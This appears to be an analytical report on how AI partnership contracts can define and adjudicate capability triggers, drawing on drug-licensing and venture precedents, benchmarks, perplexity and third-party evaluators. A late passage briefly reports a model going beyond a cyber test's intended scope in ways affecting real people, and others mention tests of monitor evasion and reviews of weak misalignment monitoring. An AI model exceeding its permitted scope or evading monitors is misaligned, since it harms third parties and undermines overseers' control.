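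It is harder to tell which side gains, because BioSci recorded that payments changed but not whether they rose or fell. In the venture contracts, neither side gained consistently. Of all 227 new contracts, 19% were better for investors than the previous contract, 18% were better for founders, and 5% were better for investors in some terms and for founders in others. Investors did better when the company's value had not risen. When the old contract changed, the earlier investors made the concessions, because the company needed money from someone else.

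The small firms in Lerner and Tsai's study were in the opposite situation, because money had become easier to raise by the time the partners renegotiated. The small firms presumably regained some of what they had conceded. But a large partner may also renegotiate to get out of a disappointing project, and these agreements did perform worse than others.

In both cases, financing shifted the balance of power. Whether the drug or product did well or badly, one side could ask for new terms because it had found money elsewhere or because the company could not survive without its funding. Acquisitions are different because the former owners have no product left to withhold and no new investor to bring in. They can only threaten to sue, which may be why they have to dispute a milestone before anyone renegotiates it.

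### How far the rates apply to AI

An AI partnership is more like a drug alliance than an acquisition because the partners keep working together and can see each other's progress. Freshfields gives this as one reason disputes are rarer in licensing. The 16% from the acquisition data is therefore too high a starting estimate for disputes, and one restatement in twelve is closer.

Other differences make capability-contingent clauses more likely to be renegotiated than drug milestones. Drug partners can tie payments to a trial starting or a regulator accepting a filing, and they still end up arguing. The parties to a capability-contingent clause have no regulator to rely on. Their trigger is also more likely to be met. Nearly three-quarters of the drug milestones were missed, and a buyer has no reason to renegotiate a payment it clearly doesn't owe. AI systems have become more capable year after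 year, so a clause tied to a stated level of ability is less likely to lapse unnoticed. The parties will probably watch the trigger approach, and the bargaining model implies that this is when they have most to gain from new terms.

Drug deals also attach less to each condition than the AGI clause did. The 131 deals in SRS Acquiom's 2019 study had 740 milestones, or between five and six each on average. The median payment for completing a phase of clinical trials was between $30 million and $39 million, while the median drug deal was worth $410 million if everything paid out. A dispute over one such milestone therefore puts less than a tenth of the deal at risk, and reopening the contract would often cost more than it gained. The AGI clause had one trigger with several large consequences. If one contested finding could end a whole drug licence, companies would surely renegotiate more often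 than they do.

The findings about financing probably carry over best, since AI developers raise money often and in very large amounts. OpenAI's need for SoftBank's investment gave Microsoft a chance to renegotiate in 2025, much as a new funding round reopens an old venture contract. But the venture data would have predicted the outcome badly. OpenAI's value was rising, which made changes less likely in Bengtsson and Sensoy's sample, and Microsoft did not simply give way to the new investor. It could veto the reorganisation that SoftBank's money depended on, and it got most of what it wanted on the AGI clause. Ordinary venture investors must also consent to changes in their rights, but they have much less bargaining power than Microsoft had, because the company will often run out of cash if they refuse.

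A reasonable starting estimate for an AI contract is about a one-in-six chance that the clause will be rewritten within the first several years. The estimate should be much higher for a clause with one large, undefined trigger in a contract with a lab that will need new investors. It could be lower for a clause that releases modest sums as the lab passes tests both sides already use. Nobody has data on enough AI contracts to say how much higher or lower, and the one well-documented case, in which the partners rewrote the clause and then removed it within six months, was unusual even by venture capital standards.

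## Defining the trigger

Drug companies have written milestones into contracts for decades, and even their most precise ones can be disputed. Freshfields advises negotiators to pick objective events that both sides already expect the development plan to produce. The table lists five common milestones and the gaps a drafter still has to fill in each. An "indication" is the disease or group of patients that an approval covers.

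| Milestone | What is precise | What still causes argument |
|---|---|---|
| First patient dosed | The date, which the trial site records | Whether a small exploratory trial counts, or a trial of a replacement molecule |
| Trial completed | The end date, if the contract says how to fix it | Whether a trial with poor results counts; what "successful" means |
| Application accepted | The regulator's letter | Which regulator, and for which indication |
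| Approval granted | The regulator's decision | Which indication and country; whether a conditional approval counts |
| Sales above a figure | The total in the accounts | Which discounts and returns to subtract; whether to count one year or all years |

### Drug milestones

Angelini and Waldron consider a licensee that finishes a Phase II trial, a mid-sized study of whether a drug works, and dislikes the results. If the contract requires payment on completion, the licensee still owes the money, even though it may run another Phase II trial or give up on the drug. One remedy is to require payment when the next phase starts. Phase III trials are expensive, so a licensee will rarely begin one unless it believes in the drug, and the contract doesn't have to define success. The disadvantage for the licensor is that the licensee now controls the timing and can put the trial off.

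The other remedy is to keep completion as the trigger but require particular results, such as meeting the primary endpoints (the main outcomes) set out in the study protocol. The scientists then write down what counts as success before they see any data. A drug can still meet its endpoints by too small a margin to be worth selling, and the licensee then pays for a trial it regards as a failure.

A contract that ties payment to approval needs to say what the approval must cover. Suppose the FDA approves a cancer drug only for patients with a rare mutation, who make up a twentieth of the market the partners had in mind. If the contract just says "approval", the licensee owes the full payment. Naming the indication fixes that, but it hurts the licensor if the drug turns out to work best against a different disease. Too much precision can also lead to disputes. The milestones for Auris Health,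 a surgical robotics company, named one FDA approval route, and its former owners went to court after the agency required another.

Sales are the easiest trigger to count, but the contract still has to say how. A drug that sells $400 million, $500 million and $600 million in its first three years passes a cumulative target of $1 billion in the third year but misses an annual target of $1 billion every year. "Net sales" also depends on which deductions the parties negotiate. Even so, sales milestones made up 64% of the value of early-stage deals in 2025, and development milestones 33%, according to a Mondaq article that draws on a database of more than 200 life-sciences deals. Ease of counting is probably only part of the reason for the larger share, since a licensee that owes a sales payment also has revenue from those sales to pay it with.

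Deadlines also cause disputes, which Angelini and Waldron suggest softening by varying the size of the payment with the date of the event. A licensor whose drug wins approval a month late then loses some of the money instead of all of it.

### Technical conditions in venture tranches

Kaplan and Stromberg found few technical conditions in the venture contracts they collected, and those few show why such conditions are rare. One was the completion of clinical tests, which, like a Phase II trial, leaves open whether poor results count. Another was the approval of a patent, which is easy to prove, but the patent may be worthless. Angelini and Waldron advise paying only for patents whose claims are likely to keep competitors out, and their advice, though written for licences, applies here too.

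A condition based on an engineering result is harder to define. If a start-up will receive $12 million when its robot "passes a picking test", it could choose an easy test. Even if the contract requires the robot to pick 950 out of 1,000 items from a bin, the parties must still agree on the items, the speed, the number of attempts and whether a person may step in when the robot jams. Without a speed requirement, a robot that takes a minute per item might pass and still be too slow to be useful in a warehouse.

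The employee share condition in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample combined a precise term, a second major version, with a vague one, "significant new functionality". A version number is easy to verify, but the company can just as easily meet the requirement by calling any release version two. The vague term was there to prevent that. It would be hard to enforce in a close case, but it would probably rule out an old product with a new number.

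### Words

An AI trigger raises four practical questions. Can a party prove that it has occurred? How closely does it track what the parties care about? How easily can one party game it? How long will it remain both unmet and meaningful?

A verbal definition of AGI is close to what the parties care about, but it is very hard to prove that a system meets it. Thomas (2025) defines a contract term as vague to the extent that its interpreter has to supply its content, and the definition in OpenAI's charter leaves a lot to the interpreter. Suppose that AI systems outperform people in jobs that account for 60% of wages but only 40% of working hours. Whether they outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" then depends on whether the interpreter measures work by wages or hours. The interpreter also has to decide whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, and whether a system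 that does better work at ten times the price counts as outperforming them.

A trigger defined in words stays usable for a long time because it has no maximum score for models to reach and a lab can't train a model to satisfy it. The parties can game it only by arguing about whether it has been met.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a score, so a court can check whether a model reached a stated number. But a benchmark is useful for only a limited time. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. If two companies had written a contract in 2020 with a threshold of 90%, GPT-4.1 would have met it five years later,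 but no model would ever have met a threshold of 95% without cheating.

Newer tests can stop being useful much faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize's verified results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A drafter who chose a 50% threshold in March to mark a distant breakthrough would have seen it passed within eight months.

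The two November scores also show that a trigger needs more than a named test and a number. With a threshold of 75%, the same model would have met the trigger on one setup and missed it on the other, so each side would have had a genuine ARC Prize result to show the judge.

A high score may also matter little to the parties. An investor cares whether a model can do work that customers will pay for, and a ten-point rise on a test can reflect a large change in that ability or almost none.

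Researchers have tried to get round the limits of single tests by combining many into one index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes to place models on a common scale. A lab would find it harder to train for dozens of tests than for one. The index can also outlast any test in it if somebody keeps adding harder ones, but the contract then depends on an outside party to maintain it. Versions of the index also use different scales. Epoch AI described it as rising by about 0.6 units a year, whereas scores on the version Anthropic uses internally are well above 100. A threshold in points therefore means nothing unless the contract specifies the version and what happens if Epoch AI stops publishing it.

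### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "50% time horizon" is one of four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. A partner can understand it without knowing anything about AI, and it tracks a model's value better than an exam score does because customers pay for finished work.

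*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a LessWrong post, points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones tend to require specialist skill in machine learning and code. A model can therefore gain hours on METR's time-horizon measure by getting better at programming, without getting better at long tasks in general. This would be a problem for an investor who wants a system that can run a law firm's back office, though not for one who wants a coding product.

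A contract about replacing employees should also require a success rate above 50%, because a model that finishes half of its eight-hour tasks may be a useful assistant but can't replace an employee. A long-task test can run out of tasks. Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*, a weak source, says that METR could no longer reliably measure an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview because METR had no tasks long enough. Writing new ones is slow, since someone has to do each task first to find out how long it takes.

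### Perplexity

A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better for both.

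OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use such figures, together with other measurements, to set common limits, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised the plan as requiring safeguards before each step up. This would be a promise among competitors, not a contract term between partners, but like a capability-contingent clause, it would change a developer's freedom to act when a model reached a stated level.

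Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss misses progress made after the first stage of training, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push labs to put more effort into the later stage.

A perplexity trigger can miss progress made through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Perplexity measures the model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes later. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored only 137.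 GPT-4.5 would have met a trigger set at a loss of 0.89, but the more capable o3 would not.

The gaming objection depends on who benefits from the trigger. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's reasoning that a lab can adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, and so escape the limit with almost no sacrifice. Larsen and two co-authors give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives Z a probability of zero. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude, but they worry more about subtler changes, where it may be unclear what counts as gaming.

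A lab would only want a worse score if reaching the trigger would hurt it. If the trigger brings the lab money, as in most milestone deals, the danger is that test text leaks into the training data and makes the score look better. A partner would struggle to rule that out for OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI measured them on text held out from its own codebase. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. A commercial contract would need a dataset like this, plus access to the model before its later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores vary with the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, so even scores for two models from one lab may not be strictly comparable.

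Drafters can hardly predict when a perplexity trigger will be met. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Drafters who relied on the older trend would have expected a fall of 0.11 to take five years, but at the newer rate it takes about eight and a half months.

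Kaplan would use other measures alongside loss. According to Faisal, these are a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the figures. Most commercial partners need only the capability score, but a contract that makes access depend on safety conditions could use the evasion tests.

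### Money and the share of work

Revenue is the easiest of these triggers to verify, because accountants already check it. The reported $100 billion profit test in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract lost much of that advantage because it depended on what OpenAI's systems *could* earn. A trigger based on money already received avoids the forecast, but the contract needs to define revenue as carefully as a drug licence defines net sales. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on Azure and passed on 20% of the revenue, a $100 sale could have counted as $100 of OpenAI's business or as $20.

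The main objection to a revenue trigger is that revenue is a poor measure of capability. A lab could double its sales by cutting prices or hiring salespeople, or it could build a far better model and keep it for internal use. It can also move income across a deadline by signing a large customer a month early. This doesn't matter much for a clause that only changes payments, since money is what the parties care about. But a clause meant to change who controls a powerful system could take effect years too early or too late if it depends on revenue.

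The share of work that AI does is closer to the purpose of such a clause, but much harder to measure. Suppose that engineers at a lab used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI now writes 90% of the code. AI has automated 90% of coding or 27% of engineering, depending on the denominator. The denominator also changes as engineers take up new work, such as checking the AI's code. Only the lab has the records, and it can change the result by deciding which tasks to give to AI. An auditor could still apply an agreed method, but the parties would have to agree on it before they knew whom it favoured.

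| Trigger | Provable to an outsider | Close to what the parties want | Ease of gaming | Working life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal definition of AGI | Hardly | Very | Low, except by argument | Long |
| One benchmark score | Yes, with a fixed setup | Loosely | High if the questions are public | Months to a few years |
| Composite index | Yes, with a fixed version | Somewhat | Moderate | Longer, if somebody maintains it |
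| Length of task | Mostly | Fairly | Moderate | Until the tasks run out |
| Perplexity | Only with shared data and access | Loosely | High | Unpredictable |
| Revenue or profit already earned | Yes | For payments, yes; for ability, no | Moderate | Long |
| Share of work automated | With difficulty | Fairly | High | Long |

Revenue is the best trigger when the clause only affects payments. When the clause changes access or control, a test based on finished tasks looks best, provided the drafter deals with gaming and the supply of tasks.

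### One trigger, redrafted three times

Suppose a lab and an investor begin with this term:

> The Investor's exclusive licence ends when the Lab develops a system that can do the work of a software engineer.

Both companies know what they mean, and neither could prove it. The obvious repair is to name a test:

> The licence ends when a Lab model scores at least 60% on the Named Coding Test.

A court can now settle most disputes by looking at a score. In exchange, the parties have replaced an engineer's job with an exam, which leaves out deciding what to build and talking to colleagues. If the questions are public, the lab can train on similar ones, and it will want to do so because the end of exclusivity lets it sell elsewhere. The term also has the same gap that the two ARC-AGI-3 results exposed, since it does not fix the setup. The next draft does:

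> The licence ends when a model that the Lab sells to customers completes at least 60% of 200 unpublished tasks. Each task must have taken experienced engineers four to eight hours. The model has one attempt at each, with the tools and budget in Schedule A.

Unpublished tasks are harder to train for, and the schedule prevents an argument about tools. The lab also can't end the licence with a prototype too expensive to sell. But the tasks average six hours each, so they take 1,200 hours of engineers' time before anybody has checked them. This definition also lets the lab affect the trigger date by choosing when to release a model.

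Chance becomes a problem too. A model that would complete 57% of such tasks in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of reaching 60% on any particular set of 200. If the lab can demand a fresh set whenever it likes, five attempts give that model about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. The last draft addresses this and the working life of the tasks:

> The model must pass two consecutive rounds, six months apart. Each round uses new tasks drawn from the Investor's recently completed engineering work. If models begin to pass almost every task, the tester will substitute longer tasks of comparable relevance.

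The weaker model's chance of passing two given rounds drops to about 4%, and the tasks are closer to what the investor cares about. However, a model with a true rate of 63%, which deserves to pass, now fails at least one of two rounds nearly a third of the time, and even a successful lab waits an extra six months. The investor supplies the work, so it could pick difficult tasks. The phrase "comparable relevance" is also vague, and someone will have to interpret it when the test has stopped working and the parties most need an answer.

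### The case for leaving a trigger vague

That phrase may still be a sensible choice. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, argue that parties can pay at the front end, by negotiating precise terms, or at the back end, by having a court work out what a vague term requires. In their example, if a contract requires a widget to weigh ten pounds, the court only has to decide which evidence of the weight to believe. If the contract requires a widget of "merchantable quality", the court must also decide what makes a widget merchantable, and weight is just one possible indicator.

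The parties always pay the front-end cost of drafting a trigger, but they pay the back-end cost of litigating it only if a dispute arises and they do not settle. Suppose that a precise AI trigger would cost $2 million in engineers' and lawyers' time, while a vague one would cost $200,000 to write and $5 million to litigate. If there is a 10% chance of litigation, the vague trigger has an expected cost of $700,000 and is cheaper. At a 50% chance, its expected cost is $2.7 million, and the precise trigger is cheaper. If AI progress is likely to reach the trigger within the contract's life, the chance of litigation is closer to 50% than to 10%.

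Vague terms also let whoever applies them use hindsight. Scott and Triantis recommend precise terms where a proxy will be accurate whatever happens, and vague ones where the best proxy depends on how the future turns out. A benchmark score, unlike a weight in pounds, won't mean the same thing in ten years. A drafter in 2020 might have picked MMLU, but a judge or an expert in 2026 would know not to use it. This reasoning favors describing a capability loosely and leaving a judge or an expert to decide later whether it has been reached.

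They also argue that a vague term can be useful even if courts make mistakes. Suppose an agent would like to invest $30 in a project, and the contract requires $60. A court with poor evidence will sometimes punish an agent who spent $60 and excuse one who spent $30. As long as the agent who spent less is more likely to lose, the clause still encourages the agent to spend more. If damages rise with the size of the shortfall, the agent may even spend $61 to be safe. The effect is weaker when the choice is all or nothing, as it often is with capability triggers, where a court must decide whether or not a licence has ended.

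*Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010) argues that the cost of a lawsuit can help the parties by discouraging weak claims. A company that knows its evidence is poor will hesitate to spend millions trying to prove that a model is AGI. But this works only if a weak claim does no damage during the case, and a premature declaration of AGI could have hurt Microsoft badly.

A deeper objection comes from Thomas, who argues in *Rational Contract Design* that negotiators hold back information and weigh their own costs rather than the total, and that nobody can fully compare the costs and benefits anyway. Thomas proposes a decision tree, a short series of planned questions, for choosing between vague and precise terms. The point about private costs applies to the licence example in the bargaining model, where doubt about the trigger cut the lab's payoff from 80 to 40 and raised the investor's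 from 20 to 60. The investor would gain from a vague trigger even if it raised their combined costs, and might present it as a way to save time. A lab that hears this suggestion should ask how a precise trigger would be worded.

Scott and Triantis argue that parties can combine the two kinds of term and so limit what a court may consider. The software-engineer trigger could keep its broad standard but list the evidence that counts, such as results on unpublished tasks, and exclude public benchmarks and the lab's own announcements. Someone applying the standard in five years could then use a test that does not exist yet, but could not accept a press release as proof.

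## Choosing who decides that the trigger has been met

The person applying that standard in five years could be the lab's own director, an independent engineer or a judge, and the choice can matter as much as the wording. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI kept their definition of AGI but changed who applied it.

The licence example from the bargaining model gives a rough estimate of how much money depends on this choice. If legal costs are equal, the lab can expect to collect 80 times the probability that the decider finds the trigger met. That is 80 if the lab decides alone, 40 if a court is equally likely to go either way, and nothing if the investor decides alone. A decider who is ten percentage points more likely to favour one side therefore moves 8 from one company to the other, even if the companies settle without a ruling.

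### When the parties decide for themselves

Letting one party decide costs almost nothing and takes a day. But that party may declare the trigger early if it gains from it, or never declare it if it loses. A party that controls the test can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. A company needs that freedom in a voluntary policy because it will learn that some thresholds were badly drawn, but a partner whose licence depended on the threshold could not accept the other side changing it alone.

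One party can safely decide alone that the trigger has been met if that decision goes against its own interests. If a licensee says it owes the licensor a milestone payment, nobody needs to check. A contract can therefore let the party that stands to lose concede at any time, and send only contested cases to someone else. Requiring both parties to agree costs just as little, but it fails in contested cases because the party that would lose can refuse.

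Partners in a drug deal often set up a joint steering committee, where each company typically has one vote, however many people it sends. If the votes differ, the question goes to senior executives for a fixed period. If they can't settle it, one company has the final say on listed subjects, which for the licensee might include marketing. A careful licensor keeps the questions of whether a milestone has occurred and whether to amend the contract off that list, because otherwise the licensee could decide what it owes.

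How much money each company has at signing strongly affects who gets the final say. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) includes a case study of the drug-delivery company ALZA, which had little more than $1 million in the bank when it signed with Ciba-Geigy in 1978 and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. Ciba-Geigy got a super-majority on the joint board that approved research projects, plus eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's own board. ALZA's researchers bypassed Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and the companies agreed to end the alliance in 1981.

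Repligen was in better financial shape when it signed with Eli Lilly in 1992, and the two divided control by expertise. Repligen had most of the control over developing the lead drug, and Lilly had full control over marketing. These are only two cases, but Lerner and Merges found the same link between money and control in a larger sample.

Freshfields describes joint committees as forums for sharing information as well as making decisions. An AI partnership could use one to notice that a model is getting close to the trigger. But the committee would be poorly suited to deciding whether a trigger worth billions has been met, because its members work for the two companies that disagree.

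Venture contracts commonly have the start-up's board certify that a milestone has been met, often with the approval of the directors whom the investors chose. Investors holding an agreed majority of the shares can usually waive the milestone, which suits those who like the company and want to pay early. But the arrangement gives the founder little protection against investors who have lost interest, because their directors can withhold approval. If a lab and its largest investor copied it, the investor would in effect decide whether the trigger had been met.

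### The advantage of a regulator

The law requires the FDA to rule on a drug, and it would reach the same decision if the licence had no milestone. The licensee needs approval to sell the drug anyway, so using the decision as a trigger adds no cost. The licensee pays the FDA a review fee, but the fee is the same whether or not the drug is approved. Neither partner can hurry the agency, dismiss it or offer it a share of the milestone payment.

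The FDA is also slow. Its target for a standard review of a new drug is ten months after it accepts the application, but this matters little to the partners, who would have to wait for permission to sell anyway. The larger weakness is that the FDA may decide a different question from the one in the contract. The former owners of Auris Health ran into this problem when the agency required a different approval route from the one their contract specified.

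AI partners have to appoint someone to decide whether the trigger has been met, pay them and agree what they may look at. The two sides can disagree about each of these, and drug partners never have to discuss them.

### Expert, arbitrator or court

In expert determination, a named specialist makes a binding decision on a specific technical question and may investigate it without hearings. All other questions stay with the court. An arbitrator instead acts as a private judge, who hears both sides, decides questions of fact and law, and can order one side to pay. US federal law lets a court overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, evident bias or the arbitrator exceeding the powers the contract gave.

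The Delaware Court of Chancery, where Amazon and OpenAI agreed to bring any lawsuit over their letter, distinguished experts from arbitrators in *Penton v. Informa* (2018). It treated an accounting firm as an expert, largely because the contract said the firm would act as one. A year earlier, in *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse*, the Delaware Supreme Court had shown how much can depend on the limits of an expert's job. Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business and claimed more than $2 billion through a price adjustment that an independent auditor was to settle. Most of the claim rested on the argument that the seller's past accounts had broken accounting rules. The court held that the auditor could consider only changes between signing and closing, and so could not decide that argument.

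Drafters of a capability-contingent clause should therefore state which kind of decider they want and list the questions it may answer. The redrafted software-engineer clause, for example, ends a licence when a model that the lab sells to customers completes 60% of 200 tasks. An engineer can determine whether the model completed 120 of them. But whether a model given free to ten research partners counts as one the lab "sells to customers" depends on what the contract means. Unless the contract lets the expert decide that question, the losing party will have a reason to take it to court, and a court will probably have to answer it.

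Courts are the slowest and most expensive choice. Freshfields warns that milestone cases can require extensive investigation of what each person did, when and why, and that their results are unpredictable. A judge would also have to decide which company's AI experts to believe. But a judge has no stake in the outcome, and errors are easier to correct than in arbitration because the parties can appeal.

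| Decider | Cost | Speed | Bias | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party | Almost none | A day | Towards itself | Declares too early or never |
| Both by agreement | Almost none | Days | Towards the party that gains from delay | That party refuses |
| Joint committee | Staff time | Weeks | Towards whoever has the final say | Deadlock |
| Regulator | None beyond the usual review | Months | None about the payment | Answers a different question; no equivalent for AI |
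| Named expert | Moderate | Weeks to months | Towards a regular client | Lacks access, declines the job or goes beyond its question |
| Arbitrator | High | Months to over a year | Small, if both sides choose | Makes a mistake that nobody can correct |
| Court | Highest | A year or more | None | Depends on the parties' rival experts |

### Who could do the FDA's job for AI

METR comes closest to having the needed expertise. It worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside AI companies, so it isn't tied to one lab. But when METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, it could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. It used other evidence to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects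 lasting several weeks. If a contract had set its trigger at a level above those 38 tasks, the test alone would not have shown whether the model met it.

METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force METR to stand aside, and adds that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. A partnership contract could solve the revocation problem by having both companies appoint the expert jointly, so that neither could dismiss it alone. This would not remove the social ties, which would worry an investor more than a lab.

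The UK AI Security Institute is a government body and, like the FDA, has no stake in a private licence. It can also get unusual access to models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute tested Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models switched off, and published its own report of what went wrong. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Any contract that requires a test like this should settle beforehand who pays for such harm. The institute chooses its own topics, mostly in security, so two companies can't count on it to examine whatever their licence depends on.

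Benchmark operators such as ARC Prize and Epoch AI resemble the FDA in another way, since they score models for their own reasons and the same score can serve many contracts. They can certify a score cheaply and within days. But the score may not measure what the parties care about, and an operator may accept money from a lab it scores.

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they are checking. Each auditor will also be working for the lab it audits. Auditors would still be well placed to certify facts for someone else to use in deciding whether the trigger has been met, such as which version of a model the lab tested and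 when it first gave that version to its own staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators alongside METR. It sets conditions for the role, including expertise and holding no equity in the company. An investor would want the same conditions to apply to its own side. A consultancy that sells cloud projects for the investor also has a conflict of interest.

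These bodies would all struggle to rule on a trigger that depended on whether a model was safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. Partners could ask evaluators to share as much evidence with them privately, and the losing party might accept a finding more readily if it could follow the reasoning.

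### What the decider is allowed to see

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026 with different levels of access. Each time it agreed that the risk in question was low, but its view of Anthropic's evidence varied considerably depending on what it could see.

In May, METR (2026) examined the argument that Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

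The October review covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

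METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came in November after much wider access, is the review most like a ruling on a trigger. It concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which appears to be a doubling of research speed. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report put the central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. If a licence had ended at a factor of two, a reader of the public report would have concluded that the trigger was unmet, while METR might have concluded that it was met.

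The three reviews asked different questions, so access doesn't explain every difference between them. Uncertainty also remained even with more access. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, a capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff were not unanimous. A panel needs a rule for cases like this, such as treating the trigger as met if it is more likely than not to have occurred.

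METR's access also had limits. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and researchers' time, but it could decline requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto what METR's six resident evaluators publish. Anthropic can still redact, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers.

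Licensing partners that also compete, as Microsoft and OpenAI do, have the same difficulty. One answer is to let the panel see everything and give its reasons to both companies, but share the sensitive details only with their outside lawyers.

### A procedure with time limits

A capability-contingent clause needs a procedure that produces a decision even when one company doesn't want one. The table shows a possible procedure for the software-engineer clause, with time limits in calendar days.

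| Step | Limit | If a party or the panel misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: either company names the model and gives its evidence | At most once every six months | Not applicable |
| Reply: the other company concedes or contests | 10 days | Silence counts as contesting |
| Access: the lab gives the panel a frozen copy of the model and the agreed tools | 14 days | The panel assumes the result that hurts the lab |
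| Test: the panel runs the agreed tasks | 45 days | The panel decides on the results it has |
| Finding: a majority decides and gives written reasons | 15 days | The default applies |
| Appeal: one, to a single arbitrator | 10 days to file, 30 to decide | The finding stands |

A contested notice would lead to a final decision in 94 days, or 124 with an appeal. The test is shorter than METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic because the panel has a narrower question to answer and the parties have already agreed on the tasks. Either company can give notice, whereas under the published October 2025 terms only OpenAI could start the process.

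If the lab refuses access to the model, the contract should assume whichever result hurts the lab. This works both for a lab that wants the licence to end, which already has every reason to hand over the model, and for a lab that would lose money from a finding, which might otherwise claim that its security team needs another month. If the investor supplies the tasks, the panel should be able to substitute its own when the investor's are late.

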